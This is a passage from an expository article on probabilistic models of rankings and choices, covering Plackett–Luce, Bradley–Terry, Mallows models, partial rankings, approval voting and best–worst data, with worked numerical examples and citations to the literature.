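To get a ranking from Luce's model, choose the best option from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With x₁ the first choice and xₙ the last, this gives

P(x₁≻x₂≻…≻xₙ) = w(x₁)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)) × w(x₂)/(w(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)) × … × w(xₙ₋₁)/(w(xₙ₋₁) + w(xₙ)).

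Plackett presented the Plackett–Luce model as a model of a horse race, in which a horse's chance of coming second, given the winner, is its chance of winning a race without that winner. Marden describes an equivalent model in which we draw coloured balls at random from a vase and rank the colours in the order they first appear.

Let A, B and C have worths 3, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 3/6, and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so A≻B≻C has probability 1/3. The other five work the same way:

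| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 3/6 × 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A≻C≻B | 3/6 × 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B≻A≻C | 2/6 × 3/4 | 1/4 |
| B≻C≻A | 2/6 × 1/4 | 1/12 |
| C≻A≻B | 1/6 × 3/5 | 1/10 |
| C≻B≻A | 1/6 × 2/5 | 1/15 |

A is above B in the first, second and fifth rankings. Their probabilities sum to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 3/5, the Bradley–Terry probability for worths of 3 and 2. Likewise, A is above C with probability 3/4 and B is above C with probability 2/3.

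We described this ranking as a series of separate choices, each with new noise. Drawing the noise once and sorting the totals gives the same probabilities. If we replace each total t with e^(−t), the order reverses, so the option with the smallest value ranks first. With Gumbel noise, these values are exponential waiting times whose rates are the options' worths. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once the first has run out, the time remaining for each of the others has the same distribution as at the start. The rest of the ranking therefore has the same probabilities as if we had drawn new noise for the remaining options. With Gaussian noise, sorting a single draw and redrawing at every stage generally give different ranking probabilities. Marden is inclined to regard the agreement in the Gumbel case as "a bit of a fluke" rather than a sign of a deep connection.

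### Choosing the worst first

People can also build a ranking from the bottom, by setting aside the worst option, then the worst of the rest. Suppose they pick each option as the worst with probability proportional to the inverse of its worth. For A, B and C the inverses are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, or 2, 3 and 6 after multiplying by six. C is picked as the worst with probability 6/11, and B is then picked as the worse of A and B with probability 3/5. A≻B≻C therefore has probability 6/11 × 3/5 = 18/55, slightly less than the 1/3 from choosing the best first.

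| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| A≻C≻B | 16.7% | 20.5% |
| B≻A≻C | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| B≻C≻A | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| C≻A≻B | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| C≻B≻A | 6.7% | 6.1% |

The pairwise marginals are the same in both columns. A is above B in 60% of rankings, A is above C in 75%, and B is above C in two thirds. They would match for any worths. For example, with inverse worths, B is the worse of A and B with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5, which is also the probability that A is the better under the original worths.

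An experimenter who collected only pair comparisons could therefore know all three pairwise probabilities exactly, find that Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, recover the worths 3, 2 and 1, and still not know the probability of any ranking. The two models also give different first-choice probabilities when all three options are offered. A is chosen first 50% of the time under the best-first model and 53% under the worst-first model, while C's share falls from 17% to 13%. To get from pairwise probabilities to rankings, we have to assume both that each option has a score and how the scores produce a ranking.

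The worst-first model is the score model with the sign of the Gumbel noise reversed. Pair comparisons depend only on the difference between two noise terms, which has the same distribution in both models. A ranking of three options depends on all three noise terms jointly, and the direction of the noise distribution's long tail affects its probability.

Block and Marschak, extending a result of Luce's, proved that choosing best-first and choosing worst-first can give every ranking the same probability only if all the options have equal worth. Yellott's *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (1980) traced the conflict to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution. Symmetric noise, such as Thurstone's, causes no such conflict when we sort a single draw of totals. A computer search found that for three options the two procedures never differ by more than 5 percentage points on any ranking,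 a difference Yellott thought practically impossible to detect experimentally. That seems too pessimistic for large surveys. With worths of 3, 2 and 1, a standard goodness-of-fit test on about 300 complete rankings produced worst-first would reject the best-first model about four times in five.

### The test for Bradley–Terry

Bradley–Terry makes a sharp prediction about pairwise probabilities. The log odds of i against j are log(p(i,j)/p(j,i)), and under the model they equal u(i) − u(j). Adding them up around a cycle, from i to j to k and back to i, gives

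(u(i) − u(j)) + (u(j) − u(k)) + (u(k) − u(i)) = 0.

The converse also holds. Suppose that every pairwise probability is strictly between 0 and 1 and that the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. Give one option, r, a score of zero, and give every other option i a score u(i) equal to its log odds against r. Because the log odds sum to zero around the cycle through i, j and r, the log odds of i against j equal u(i) − u(j). So a table of such probabilities fits Bradley–Terry if and only if its log odds sum to zero around every cycle. If the table includes every pair, checking cycles of three is enough. If some pairs are missing, longer cycles may need checking.

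Without logarithms, the condition for three options is

p(i,j) p(j,k) p(k,i) = p(i,k) p(k,j) p(j,i).

Bradley–Terry requires the two possible circular results of three independent comparisons among three options to be equally likely. I. J. Good derived the model from this condition in 1955. Hamilton and colleagues list the condition's other names, including the product rule and Kolmogorov's criterion. Probability theorists use Kolmogorov's criterion to recognise random processes that look the same when run backwards.

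The snack data are far from passing. The odds were 5.25 for KitKat over M&M's and 1.38 for M&M's over fruit snacks. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of KitKat over fruit snacks should be the product of these, 7.25, which is a win rate of 88%, but the observed rate was 61%. Real percentages contain sampling error, so we need a statistical test of whether the sum is further from zero than chance would explain.

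Ten options have 45 pairwise probabilities but only nine free differences in score, so the cycles impose 36 independent conditions. A similar test for Thurstone's model uses the inverse of Φ instead of the log odds. For choices from larger menus, the corresponding test is Luce's axiom, at least when data from all menus are available. Most datasets don't include every menu, or even every pair. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) gives the exact condition for choices from any collection of menus to follow Luce's rule, including cases where some options are never chosen.

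The cycle condition also follows from requiring that each option's number of wins contain all the information about the scores. If i beat j, j beat k and k beat i, reversing all three results leaves every option with the same number of wins. If only those totals matter, the original and reversed results must be equally likely, which is the product rule. For a fixed schedule of comparisons, a win over the strongest option therefore counts no more towards the fitted scores than a win over the weakest.

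### What a score means

Choice data can identify scores only up to an added constant, because adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between them, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged. Equivalently, worths of 3, 2 and 1 give the same choice probabilities as worths of 300, 200 and 100. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the two usual conventions for fixing the constant, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one option's score to zero.

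The zero point of the scores has no meaning in itself. People who love all three options and people who loathe all three can produce identical data, because nothing in the data compares the options with having none of them. The unit is also a convention. Doubling every score and the spread of the noise doesn't change which option wins each choice, so researchers fix the spread in advance and measure scores against it.

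The score differences determine the choice probabilities, and these satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Because the two noise terms have the same distribution, their difference is symmetric around zero, and p(i,j) is an increasing function of u(i) − u(j) that equals one half when the scores are equal. If i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, then u(i) ≥ u(j) ≥ u(k). The gap between i and k is then at least as large as the gap between i and j or between j and k, so i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k.

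This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. Because the snack data violate strong transitivity, the model can't fit them with any noise distribution that is the same for every option, but it can if the options have unequal noise. Suppose A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, with independent Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 3 for A and 0.5 for B and C. Then A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time.

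### The maximum-entropy argument

The last reason for choosing Bradley–Terry applies when we know little about the pairs. Suppose that every option meets every other option once, and that we know only each option's expected number of wins, x(i). Many tables of pairwise probabilities may agree with those totals. The principle of maximum entropy is to take the one that is most uncertain about the individual results, and so adds as little as possible to what we know. For pair comparisons, that means maximising

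−Σ [p(i,j) log p(i,j) + p(j,i) log p(j,i)], summed over all pairs,

while keeping the sum of p(i,j) over all opponents j equal to x(i) for every i. The standard method attaches a multiplier λ(i) to each of these constraints and sets the derivative with respect to p(i,j) to zero. The result is

log(p(i,j)/p(j,i)) = λ(i) − λ(j),

which is Bradley–Terry, with the multipliers as scores. *To stay discovered* (2018) gives this short derivation and credits it to Harry Joe, who published it in 1988. Fang and colleagues compare the model's role to that of the Gaussian distribution in statistics, as a base model for pair comparisons.

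The argument justifies Bradley–Terry as a default for someone who knows only the win totals, but the model can be badly wrong about the pairs. In the 40/35/25 population from the first section, the expected wins are 1.05 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.85 for C. The maximum-entropy table with those totals has A beating B 48% of the time instead of 65%, B beating C 58% instead of 75%, and C beating A 43% instead of 60%. The majority cycle disappears because a cycle adds one win and one loss to every option, so it can't be detected from the totals.

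## Distance from a central ranking: the Mallows model

The Mallows model uses a central ranking instead of scores, and makes every other ranking less probable the further it is from that centre. The central ranking might be the true order of some objects by weight, which judges perceive imperfectly, or a consensus from which individual tastes depart. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024) mention in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* that the model is nicknamed the normal distribution over permutations. Like the normal distribution, it has a centre and a spread.

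The usual measure of distance is the Kendall distance, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. The distance between A≻B≻C and B≻C≻A is 2, because A and B are in opposite orders, as are A and C, while B comes before C in both. The Kendall distance equals the smallest number of swaps of adjacent options that turns one ranking into the other.

Write d(σ) for the distance of a ranking σ from the centre. The model has one further parameter, the dispersion φ, which lies between 0 and 1:

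P(σ) = φ^d(σ) / Z.

Each extra disagreement multiplies the probability by φ, and the normalising constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. At φ = 0 everyone holds the central ranking, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely. With A≻B≻C as the centre and φ = 0.5, the model gives:

| Ranking | Distance | φ^d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| A≻C≻B | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
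| B≻A≻C | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| B≻C≻A | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| C≻A≻B | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| C≻B≻A | 3 | 0.125 | 4.8% |

The third column sums to 2.625, so the central ranking has probability 1/2.625 = 0.381.

Mallows reached this formula through pair comparisons. In the process that Marden describes, a person compares every pair of options separately, and each answer agrees with the central ranking with the same probability p. If the answers form a ranking, the person reports it. If they contain a cycle, the person starts again. A ranking at distance d results from exactly d answers that disagree with the central ranking, so its probability is proportional to ((1 − p)/p)^d, which is the Mallows formula with φ = (1 − p)/p. El Mesaoudi-Paul, Hüllermeier and Busa-Fekete (2018), in *Ranking Distributions based on Noisy Sorting*, doubt that anyone ranks things this way, since most attempts would fail.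 With ten options and p = 2/3, only about one attempt in 280,000 would produce a ranking.

### Building a ranking by insertion

By definition, Z is a sum over all n! rankings. It becomes a short product if we build the rankings by adding one option at a time, in the central order. The i-th option can go into any of i places. At the bottom it creates no disagreement with the centre, and each earlier option that it jumps over adds one. Its possible contributions are therefore 1, φ, φ² and so on up to φ^(i−1). Every ranking results from exactly one series of placements, and its distance from the centre is the total number of jumps. Hence

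Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)).

With φ = 0.5, the normalizing constant is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625 for three options and about 296 for ten. With ten options, the central ranking therefore has a probability of only 0.34%, but this is about 12,000 times its probability if all rankings were equally likely.

The same steps generate random rankings from the model. The ranking starts with A alone. B goes below A with probability 2/3 and above it with probability 1/3. C then goes at the bottom with probability 4/7, in the middle with probability 2/7 and at the top with probability 1/7. A≻B≻C therefore comes out with probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 0.381, matching the model. *Supporting Hard Queries over Probabilistic Preferences* (2020) defines the general version, the repeated insertion model, which allows any insertion probabilities. *MenuNet* (2026), a paper on matching markets, draws rankings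 for its experiments by insertion and notes that the time needed grows only with the square of the number of options.

### Only the gap in rank matters

Inserting an option never changes the order of the options already in place. The probability that one option stands above another therefore doesn't depend on options that come after both in the central ranking. Building the ranking from the bottom shows that it doesn't depend on options that come before both either. If i is k places above j in the centre, then

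p(i,j) = (k + 1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k).

For neighbours in the central ranking, this reduces to 1/(1 + φ), or 0.667 when φ = 0.5. With the same φ, the probability that the first of three options is ranked above the last is 0.762, which is also the sum of the first three probabilities in the table. The dispersion parameter φ is the odds of an inversion between neighbours, so the probability of one is φ/(1 + φ), which is never more than a half. *The Entropy and Crossentropy of Generalized Mallows Models* (2025) instead describes φ itself as the probability of an inversion.

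Bradley–Terry with equally spaced scores also makes pairwise probabilities depend only on the gap in rank, but these probabilities grow faster as the gap widens. The table compares the two models when neighbours keep their order with probability 2/3 in both.

| Gap in rank | Mallows | Bradley–Terry, equal spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
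| 9 | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The bigger difference is that Bradley–Terry scores can be unequally spaced. They can represent one runner far ahead of a close pack, whereas the Mallows model gives every pair of neighbours in the central ranking the same probability. The Mallows model also rules out near-ties unless φ is close to 1. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that no pairwise probability can lie between φ/(1 + φ) and 1/(1 + φ), which at φ = 0.5 excludes probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3.

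The Mallows model can also be written as a series of choices, like Plackett–Luce. At each step, an option's relative chance of being picked is multiplied by φ for every remaining option that the centre places above it (Ragain and Ugander, 2018, *Choosing to Rank*). In the example, A, B and C come first with odds of 4:2:1. If B comes first, A and C are neighbours in what remains of the central ranking, so A takes second place with probability 2/3. Over all rankings, however, A is above C 76% of the time. Under Plackett–Luce the two figures would be equal, because the odds between A and C don't depend on whether B is still available.

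### Finding the centre and the spread

For N independent rankings, the likelihood is φ^D/Z^N, where D is the sum of their distances from the centre. Z doesn't depend on which ranking is the centre, so for any φ between 0 and 1 the likelihood is highest when the centre is the ranking that minimizes D, called the Kemeny ranking. For each pair of options, D counts the rankings that order the pair differently from the centre, so we can find the Kemeny ranking from pairwise counts alone.

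In the 40/35/25 population from the first section, A≻B≻C disagrees with 35% of people on A and B, 60% on A and C, and 25% on B and C, an average of 1.20 disagreements per person. The next best ranking, B≻C≻A, averages 1.30. The Kemeny ranking is therefore A≻B≻C, which keeps the two larger majorities and reverses the smallest. Bradley–Terry, which uses only win totals, ranks B first.

With the centre fixed, only φ remains to be fitted. The best φ, here about 0.72, makes the model's expected distance equal the observed average. The fitted model describes this population badly. It gives 47% of the probability to three rankings that nobody holds, and it ranks C above A with probability 36%, though 60% of the population does so.

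Finding the Kemeny ranking is the NP-hard problem from the second section, and Ragain and Ugander note that it is hard even with four input rankings when there are many options. But it is easy when the majorities contain no cycles or ties, because each option's position is then one plus the number of options that beat it, as Clémençon and Irurozki explain. Under a Mallows distribution with φ below 1, majorities always agree with the central ranking, so a large enough sample from the model is an easy case. Cycles in a large sample therefore suggest that the model is wrong.

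Fitted values of φ are hard to compare between lists of different lengths. At φ = 0.5, a ranking drawn from the model reverses on average 30% of the pairs in the central ranking with three options, 16% with ten and 2% with a hundred. The percentage falls because the model in effect adds each new option at the bottom of the central ranking, where it rarely ends up above the top options.

Boehmer and colleagues found that in media rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts and the stages of the Tour de France, the level of disagreement stayed about the same as the lists got longer. The Mallows model reproduces this only if φ rises with length. For Spotify, φ was around 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 with 160. They recommend fixing the average distance as a share of the average for random rankings, and calculating φ from that. They acknowledge that the original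 version may suit rankings such as lists of the best smartphones, where a longer list adds worse products.

### Other distances and extra parameters

Other distance measures give other Mallows models. The table compares A≻B≻C≻D≻E with two rankings. In the first, E has moved from last place to first, and in the second, A and E have swapped places.

| Distance | What it counts | E≻A≻B≻C≻D | E≻B≻C≻D≻A |
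|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | pairs in opposite order | 4 | 7 |
| Footrule | differences in position | 8 | 8 |
| Spearman | squared differences in position | 20 | 32 |
| Hamming | options in a different position | 5 | 2 |
| Cayley | swaps of any two options | 4 | 1 |
| Ulam | options to take out and reinsert | 1 | 2 |

Kendall distance is the most popular, mainly because it is convenient to compute with. Liu, Crispino and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based learning from preference data*, note that only some distances, including Kendall, Hamming and Cayley, have an exact formula for Z. Spearman distance has no such formula, but its best centre is easy to find by sorting the options by average position. In the 40/35/25 population, this gives B≻A≻C, which differs from the Kemeny ranking and which nobody holds. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) learns the distance itself.

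Kendall distance gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as one at the bottom. Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci relaxed this in 1986 with the generalised Mallows model, which has a separate dispersion for each stage of the ranking. If φ is 0.2 for the choice of the best of three options and 0.9 for the choice between the other two, A comes first 81% of the time, but B then beats C only 53% of the time. This suits people who agree about the winner and little else. Z is still a simple product. The model needs n − 1 dispersions instead of one, which *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (2021) describes as too flexible in many cases. The paper also describes a version from 2020 that ties the dispersions together with a two-parameter formula.

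### Fitting from partial answers

The Kemeny ranking is a single best guess, with no measure of its uncertainty. Bayesian methods give every possible centre a probability. In *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, Vitelli, Sørensen and their colleagues developed such a method for a wide class of distances, including all those in the table. The method usually treats all n! centres as equally likely before seeing any data.

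The method also handles people who rank only their favourites or compare only some pairs. The algorithm gives each person a provisional full ranking consistent with their stated preferences. In each round, it redraws these rankings using the current centre and spread, then redraws the centre and spread using the new rankings. The share of rounds in which an option occupies a position estimates the probability that it belongs there. The provisional rankings also predict how each person would rank the remaining options.

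Cyclic answers are inconsistent with any full ranking. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) handles them with an error parameter that, when above zero, allows answers to contradict the person's underlying ranking.

### Mallows or Plackett–Luce

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on data from twelve people who ranked 20 potatoes by weight just by looking at them. The researchers then hid parts of the answers. When they kept only each person's top choices, seven on average, the Bayesian Mallows model came closer to the true order than Plackett–Luce in all ten trials. With pair comparisons, it was considerably more accurate than Bradley–Terry when each person had compared fewer than about 30% of the pairs, and about equally accurate above that. The Mallows model also carried some risk of overconfidence, as its Kendall and footrule versions assigned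 high certainty to a wrong position for one potato even with complete rankings.

The experiment was meant to illustrate the methods, not to decide between them. Potatoes suit the Mallows model well because they have a true order and everyone was trying to find it. The model has a single centre and a single spread, so it is much less suitable where people's tastes differ or where a few options stand far above the rest. Plackett–Luce has n − 1 free parameters to describe uneven gaps between options.

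Even among models with one centre and one noise parameter, Mallows is often not the best. El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues proposed another such model, in which a person sorts the options by inserting them one at a time and sometimes gets a comparison wrong. They fitted both models to half of each of 213 real datasets, including elections, film rankings and sports results, and tested them on the other half. The sorting model was closer to the data in 167 cases and Mallows in 46. They did not test Plackett–Luce, but Ragain and Ugander did, and found that models in which choices depend on the other available options predicted sushi preferences, election ballots, car races and search results better than either Mallows or Plackett–Luce.

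### Several centres instead of one

In February 2026, Clémençon and Irurozki proposed summarising a population by a consensus ranking distribution, a short list of rankings, each with a share of the people. To construct one, we divide the possible rankings into groups, find the Kemeny ranking of the people in each group, and give it a weight equal to the group's share of the population. Distortion measures what the summary loses. It is the smallest average number of pairs we would have to reverse to turn the population's rankings into the summary's.

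The COAST algorithm finds the groups with a decision tree. Each split separates the people who rank some option i above some option j from those who don't, using the pair that leaves the least disagreement within the two groups. In the 40/35/25 population, the best first split is on A against C. One group contains the 40% with A≻B≻C, and the other contains the remaining 60%, whose Kemeny ranking is B≻C≻A. The distortion falls from 1.20 with one ranking to 0.50 with two. A second split recovers the population exactly.

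In simulations with 50 options and eight tight Mallows clusters, the distortion barely fell once the tree had eight groups. Checking every possible split took about 18 minutes for 150 options and eight groups. Splitting on the pair of options that divides people most evenly took 15 seconds and usually gave similar results.

The results were less clear-cut for a well-known survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The distortion levelled off only after about 20 splits. In a tree with eight groups, each group held between 10% and 14% of the people, and two members of the same group still disagreed on an average of 17 or 18 of the 45 pairs of sushi, compared with 22.5 for two rankings drawn at random.

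## Selecting several options and reporting partial rankings

Many responses contain more than one choice but less than a full ranking. Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002) list examples from elections. Approval voting lets each voter choose any subset of the candidates, while the single transferable vote typically has voters rank their top few. Shops record baskets of several products, and survey researchers often ask people for the best and worst items on a list.

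These answers mostly have the same structure. They sort the options into groups, with an order between the groups but not within them. With four options:

- a list of the top two in order gives A≻B≻{C,D}
- an unordered choice of two gives {A,B}≻{C,D}
- naming the best and the worst gives A≻{B,C}≻D
- a ranking with ties can have a group of any size at any level

If each person has a strict ranking and reports only the groups, the probability of an answer is the sum of P(σ) over all rankings σ that keep the groups in order. The number of these rankings is the product of the factorials of the group sizes, which is 2, 4 and 2 for the first three answers. If the menu leaves out an option, that option can be anywhere in the ranking. "A is best and B is worst of A, B and C" therefore fits four rankings, one for each possible place for D.

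### Probabilities under Plackett–Luce

Let A, B, C and D have worths 4, 3, 2 and 1. The probability of a top-k list is the product of the first k factors of the Plackett–Luce formula, so "A first, B second" has probability 4/10 × 3/6 = 20%. The later factors drop out because the probabilities of the possible orders of C and D sum to one.

For an unordered set, we add up the orders in which people could have picked its members. A and B are the top two with probability 4/10 × 3/6 + 3/10 × 4/7 = 37.1%. A set of ten has 3,628,800 orders, but the exponential waiting times from the third section give a shorter formula. If X is the chosen set, R the remaining options and w(R) their total worth, then

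P(X on top) = the sum, over all subsets T of X, of (−1)^|T| w(R)/(w(R) + w(T)).

Each fraction is the probability that some option in R has a shorter waiting time than every member of T. The alternating sum is the probability that every option in X has a shorter waiting time than every option in R. For A and B it is 1 − 3/7 − 3/6 + 3/10 = 37.1%. When X contains ten options, the calculation now needs 1,024 terms. Because the waiting times are memoryless, the same formula applies to each group in turn. For "A best, D worst", A comes first with probability 4/10, and B and C then both come before D with probability 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 + 1/6, so the partial ranking has probability 23.3%.

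*Some probabilistic models of best, worst, and best–worst choices* (Marley and Louviere, 2005) develops three overlapping classes of models for such data. A common formula, maxdiff, makes the probability of naming i best and j worst proportional to w(i)/w(j). It gives 23.8% here, but it doesn't generally correspond to a single distribution over rankings. For example, B ranks above C with probability 62.5% on the menu {B,C,D} but 69.2% on the menu {B,C}.

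All these sums treat a tie as an order the person didn't report. If people really find two options equal, no strict ranking describes their preference, and the model needs a separate probability for ties. One such model assumes that people report i above j only when i's total exceeds j's by some margin. With Gumbel noise, that happens with probability w(i)/(w(i) + θw(j)), where θ is the exponential of the margin. At θ = 1.5, people put A above B 47% of the time, put B above A 33% of the time and report a tie 20% of the time.

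### Best and worst compared with one pair

"A is best and D is worst" implies that A is above D, but it contains much more information.

| Answer | Rankings that fit | Pairs settled, out of 6 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above D | 12 | 1 | 80% |
| A is best | 6 | 3 | 40% |
| A and B are the top two | 4 | 4 | 37.1% |
| A first, B second | 2 | 5 | 20% |
| A best, D worst | 2 | 5 | 23.3% |

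Choosing A as best and D as worst from {A,B,C,D} leaves only the order of B and C open. Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, repeats an observation by Marley and Louviere that this answer determines the best option in 9 of the 11 menus with at least two options, all except {B,C} and {B,C,D}. Knowing only that A ranks above D determines the best option only in {A,D}, so an analyst who records a best–worst answer as one win for A over D discards four of its five pairwise comparisons.

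### A Mallows-type model for choices from menus

The Mallows model has no comparably simple formula for choices from menus. The fastest known method for calculating them takes on the order of n² log n steps. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, found that using a different distance gives a simple formula. To calculate this distance, we go down a ranking and compare each option with the one directly below it. Whenever the central ranking reverses their order, we add the number of options below the upper one. If the central ranking is A≻B≻C, then A≻C≻B is at distance 1 and B≻A≻C is at distance 2, so swapping the top two options counts for more than swapping the bottom two.

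Summing over all compatible rankings then gives a short result. From a menu of m options, people choose the one that the centre places i-th among them with probability

φ^(i−1)/(1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

At φ = 0.5, the options on a menu of three have odds of 4:2:1. A similar formula applies to ranked lists of the top k. The drawback is that the probabilities depend only on the relative order of the options on the menu. The first of a hundred options therefore beats the last two thirds of the time, as often as it beats the second, whereas under the Mallows model it would almost always beat the last.

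Feng and Tang estimate the centre from single choices by looking for the ranking that places the fewest menu options above the ones people chose. This is a weighted version of the Kemeny problem. They tested their model on the survey of ten kinds of sushi, fitting it to 4,000 people's choices from either the full menu alone or three menus, then predicting 1,000 other people's choices from many menus. It predicted these choices better than Plackett–Luce and the Mallows model, but they fitted the Mallows model with a heuristic that they had shown to be unreliable, so the comparison is weak evidence about the Mallows model itself. Their model gave the same central ranking whether they fitted it to people's top one, top two or top three choices.

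### Approving as many options as one likes

When people decide for themselves how many options to choose, a model has to explain the number as well. In the size-independent model, which Jean-Claude Falmagne and Michel Regenwetter proposed in 1996, each voter first draws a number k and then approves the top k options in a ranking drawn independently of k. The probability of approving exactly the set X is therefore

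P(X) = P(k = |X|) × the sum of P(σ) over all rankings σ with X at the top.

With three candidates, the model implies that ballots approving one candidate give the distribution of first places, and ballots approving two give the distribution of last places. Nobody ranks the same candidate both first and last, so the model can be rejected if any candidate's shares of first and last places add up to more than 100%. Suppose half the voters rank A≻B≻C and approve only A, while the other half rank C≻B≻A and approve C and B. A's shares of first and last places are then both 100%, so the model fails. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, analysed ten three-candidate elections and mock elections, mostly held by professional organisations, and found that seven satisfied the conditions for using the model.

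Even when the model fits, the ballots may not show which candidate a majority prefers. In the 40/35/25 population from the first section, the first-place shares of A, B and C are 40%, 35% and 25%, and the last-place shares are 35%, 25% and 40%. A second population has the same shares: 15% rank A≻B≻C, 10% rank B≻C≻A, and 25% each rank A≻C≻B, B≻A≻C and C≻B≻A. In the first population 65% prefer A to B, compared with 40% in the second. Doignon and Regenwetter (1997) proved that the possible approval probabilities under the model, for a fixed distribution of k, have 2ⁿ − n − 1 dimensions. With three candidates that is four dimensions, while a ranking distribution has five free parameters.

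There is good reason to doubt that the number of options selected is independent of the ranking. In *Better-than-average uniform random variables and Eulerian numbers* (2024), a voter who knows nothing about the other votes and wants the best expected winner should approve every candidate whose utility is above the average. With utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0, that means approving two candidates, but with 10, 3, 2 and 1, only one. The number may also reflect how much the voter knows. For questions with a correct answer, *Truth-Tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2022) treats shorter ballots as more reliable and gives them more weight.

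*Random utility threshold models of subset choice* examines models in which people choose every option whose random utility reaches a threshold. In the simplest version, the threshold is fixed and the utilities are independent, so people in effect decide on each option separately. Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter proved that the size-independent model can reproduce any approval probabilities from this version, using rankings built by repeated insertion. A good fit of the size-independent model therefore doesn't show that voters first decide how many options to approve.

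### Baskets whose contents interact

Shoppers also choose several options, but a basket isn't always the top of a ranking. Toothpaste makes a toothbrush more useful, while an electric toothbrush makes an ordinary one less so. Austin Benson, Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins proposed a model in 2018 that gives a utility to the whole set. Aarts, Shmoys and Coy (2023), in *An Interpretable Determinantal Choice Model for Subset Selection*, write this utility for a set C as

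V(C) = the sum of v(i) over the items i in C, plus a correction W(C).

Adding independent Gumbel noise to each set's utility makes the probability of choosing that set proportional to exp(V(C)). Without corrections, and with all sets allowed, the model implies that people decide on each item independently. Suppose 70% of shoppers buy neither toothbrush nor toothpaste, 10% buy only a toothbrush, 10% buy only toothpaste and 10% buy both. Buying either item alone is 1/7 as common as buying neither, so without a correction, buying both would be 1/49 as common as buying neither. It is actually 1/7 as common, so the correction has to multiply the pair's weight by 7, which makes W = log 7, or about 1.95.

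Twenty products can form more than a million different baskets, so Benson and colleagues allow corrections for only a limited number of sets. Aarts and colleagues consider this approach best suited to data in which a few menus appear repeatedly. The model that Aarts and colleagues propose calculates the corrections from the similarity of the items. This covers every set, but the corrections can only be negative, so the model can describe substitutes but not complements such as a toothbrush and toothpaste.

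Tulabandhula, Sinha and Patidar (2020), in *Multi-Purchase Behavior*, object that Benson's model gives independent noise to baskets that share products. Their model starts from the probability of buying each product given the rest of the basket, with one interaction term for each pair. Across eight real datasets, its log-likelihood on held-out purchases was on average 17% better than that of competing models. Independent noise can't by itself explain a difference in fit, because for baskets of at most two products, a model with independent Gumbel noise and a correction for every pair gives exactly the same probabilities as theirs. The models can differ in which sets get corrections.

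A third approach, in *Modern column generation for estimating single- and multi-purchase ranked list choice models* (Costa, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2026), returns to rankings. Each consumer type has a ranking, which includes the option of buying nothing, and a purchase limit. The consumer buys the highest-ranked available products up to the limit. Unlike the number drawn in the size-independent model, the limit can depend on the ranking, so people who rank one product first may tend to buy more items than people who rank another first. In simulated data, allowing several purchases reduced prediction errors by up to 70% compared with a single-purchase model.

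### Which best–worst answers fit a ranking distribution

Best–worst answers from every menu contain more information than best choices alone. Mallahi-Karai and Salamat (2026), in *On the Dimension of the Best-Worst Choice Polytope*, proved in August that the number of independent best–worst probabilities is

n(n − 3)2^(n−2) + n(n − 1)/2 − n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 + n.

| Options | Ranking distribution | Best and worst | Best only |
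|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | 17 |
| 5 | 119 | 85 | 49 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 17,855 | 4,097 |

With four options, best–worst answers leave only one kind of ambiguity about how rankings are distributed in the population. A ranking is even if its Kendall distance from A≻B≻C≻D is even, and odd otherwise. A population split equally among the twelve even rankings gives the same best–worst answers on every menu as one split equally among the twelve odd rankings.

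Colonius adapted the Block–Marschak polynomials to these data. For options a and b, each polynomial gives the probability that a is ranked above b with exactly the options in a given set between them. Colonius stated as a theorem that some ranking distribution fits the data if and only if none of these polynomials is negative. Jean-Paul Doignon then showed that this condition is always necessary but is not sufficient when there are four or more options.

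One counterexample assigns a share of −5% to each of the rankings A≻B≻C≻D and B≻A≻C≻D, and 5% to each of the other 22. The shares sum to 100%, and every best–worst probability is zero or more, as is every polynomial calculated from those probabilities. Yet no real population could produce them. When the options are A, C and D, nobody names A best and D worst, and when they are B, C and D, nobody names B best and D worst. Anyone who prefers C to D must therefore prefer C to both A and B, which makes C their favourite. But 40% prefer C to D, and only 30% name C as the best of the four.

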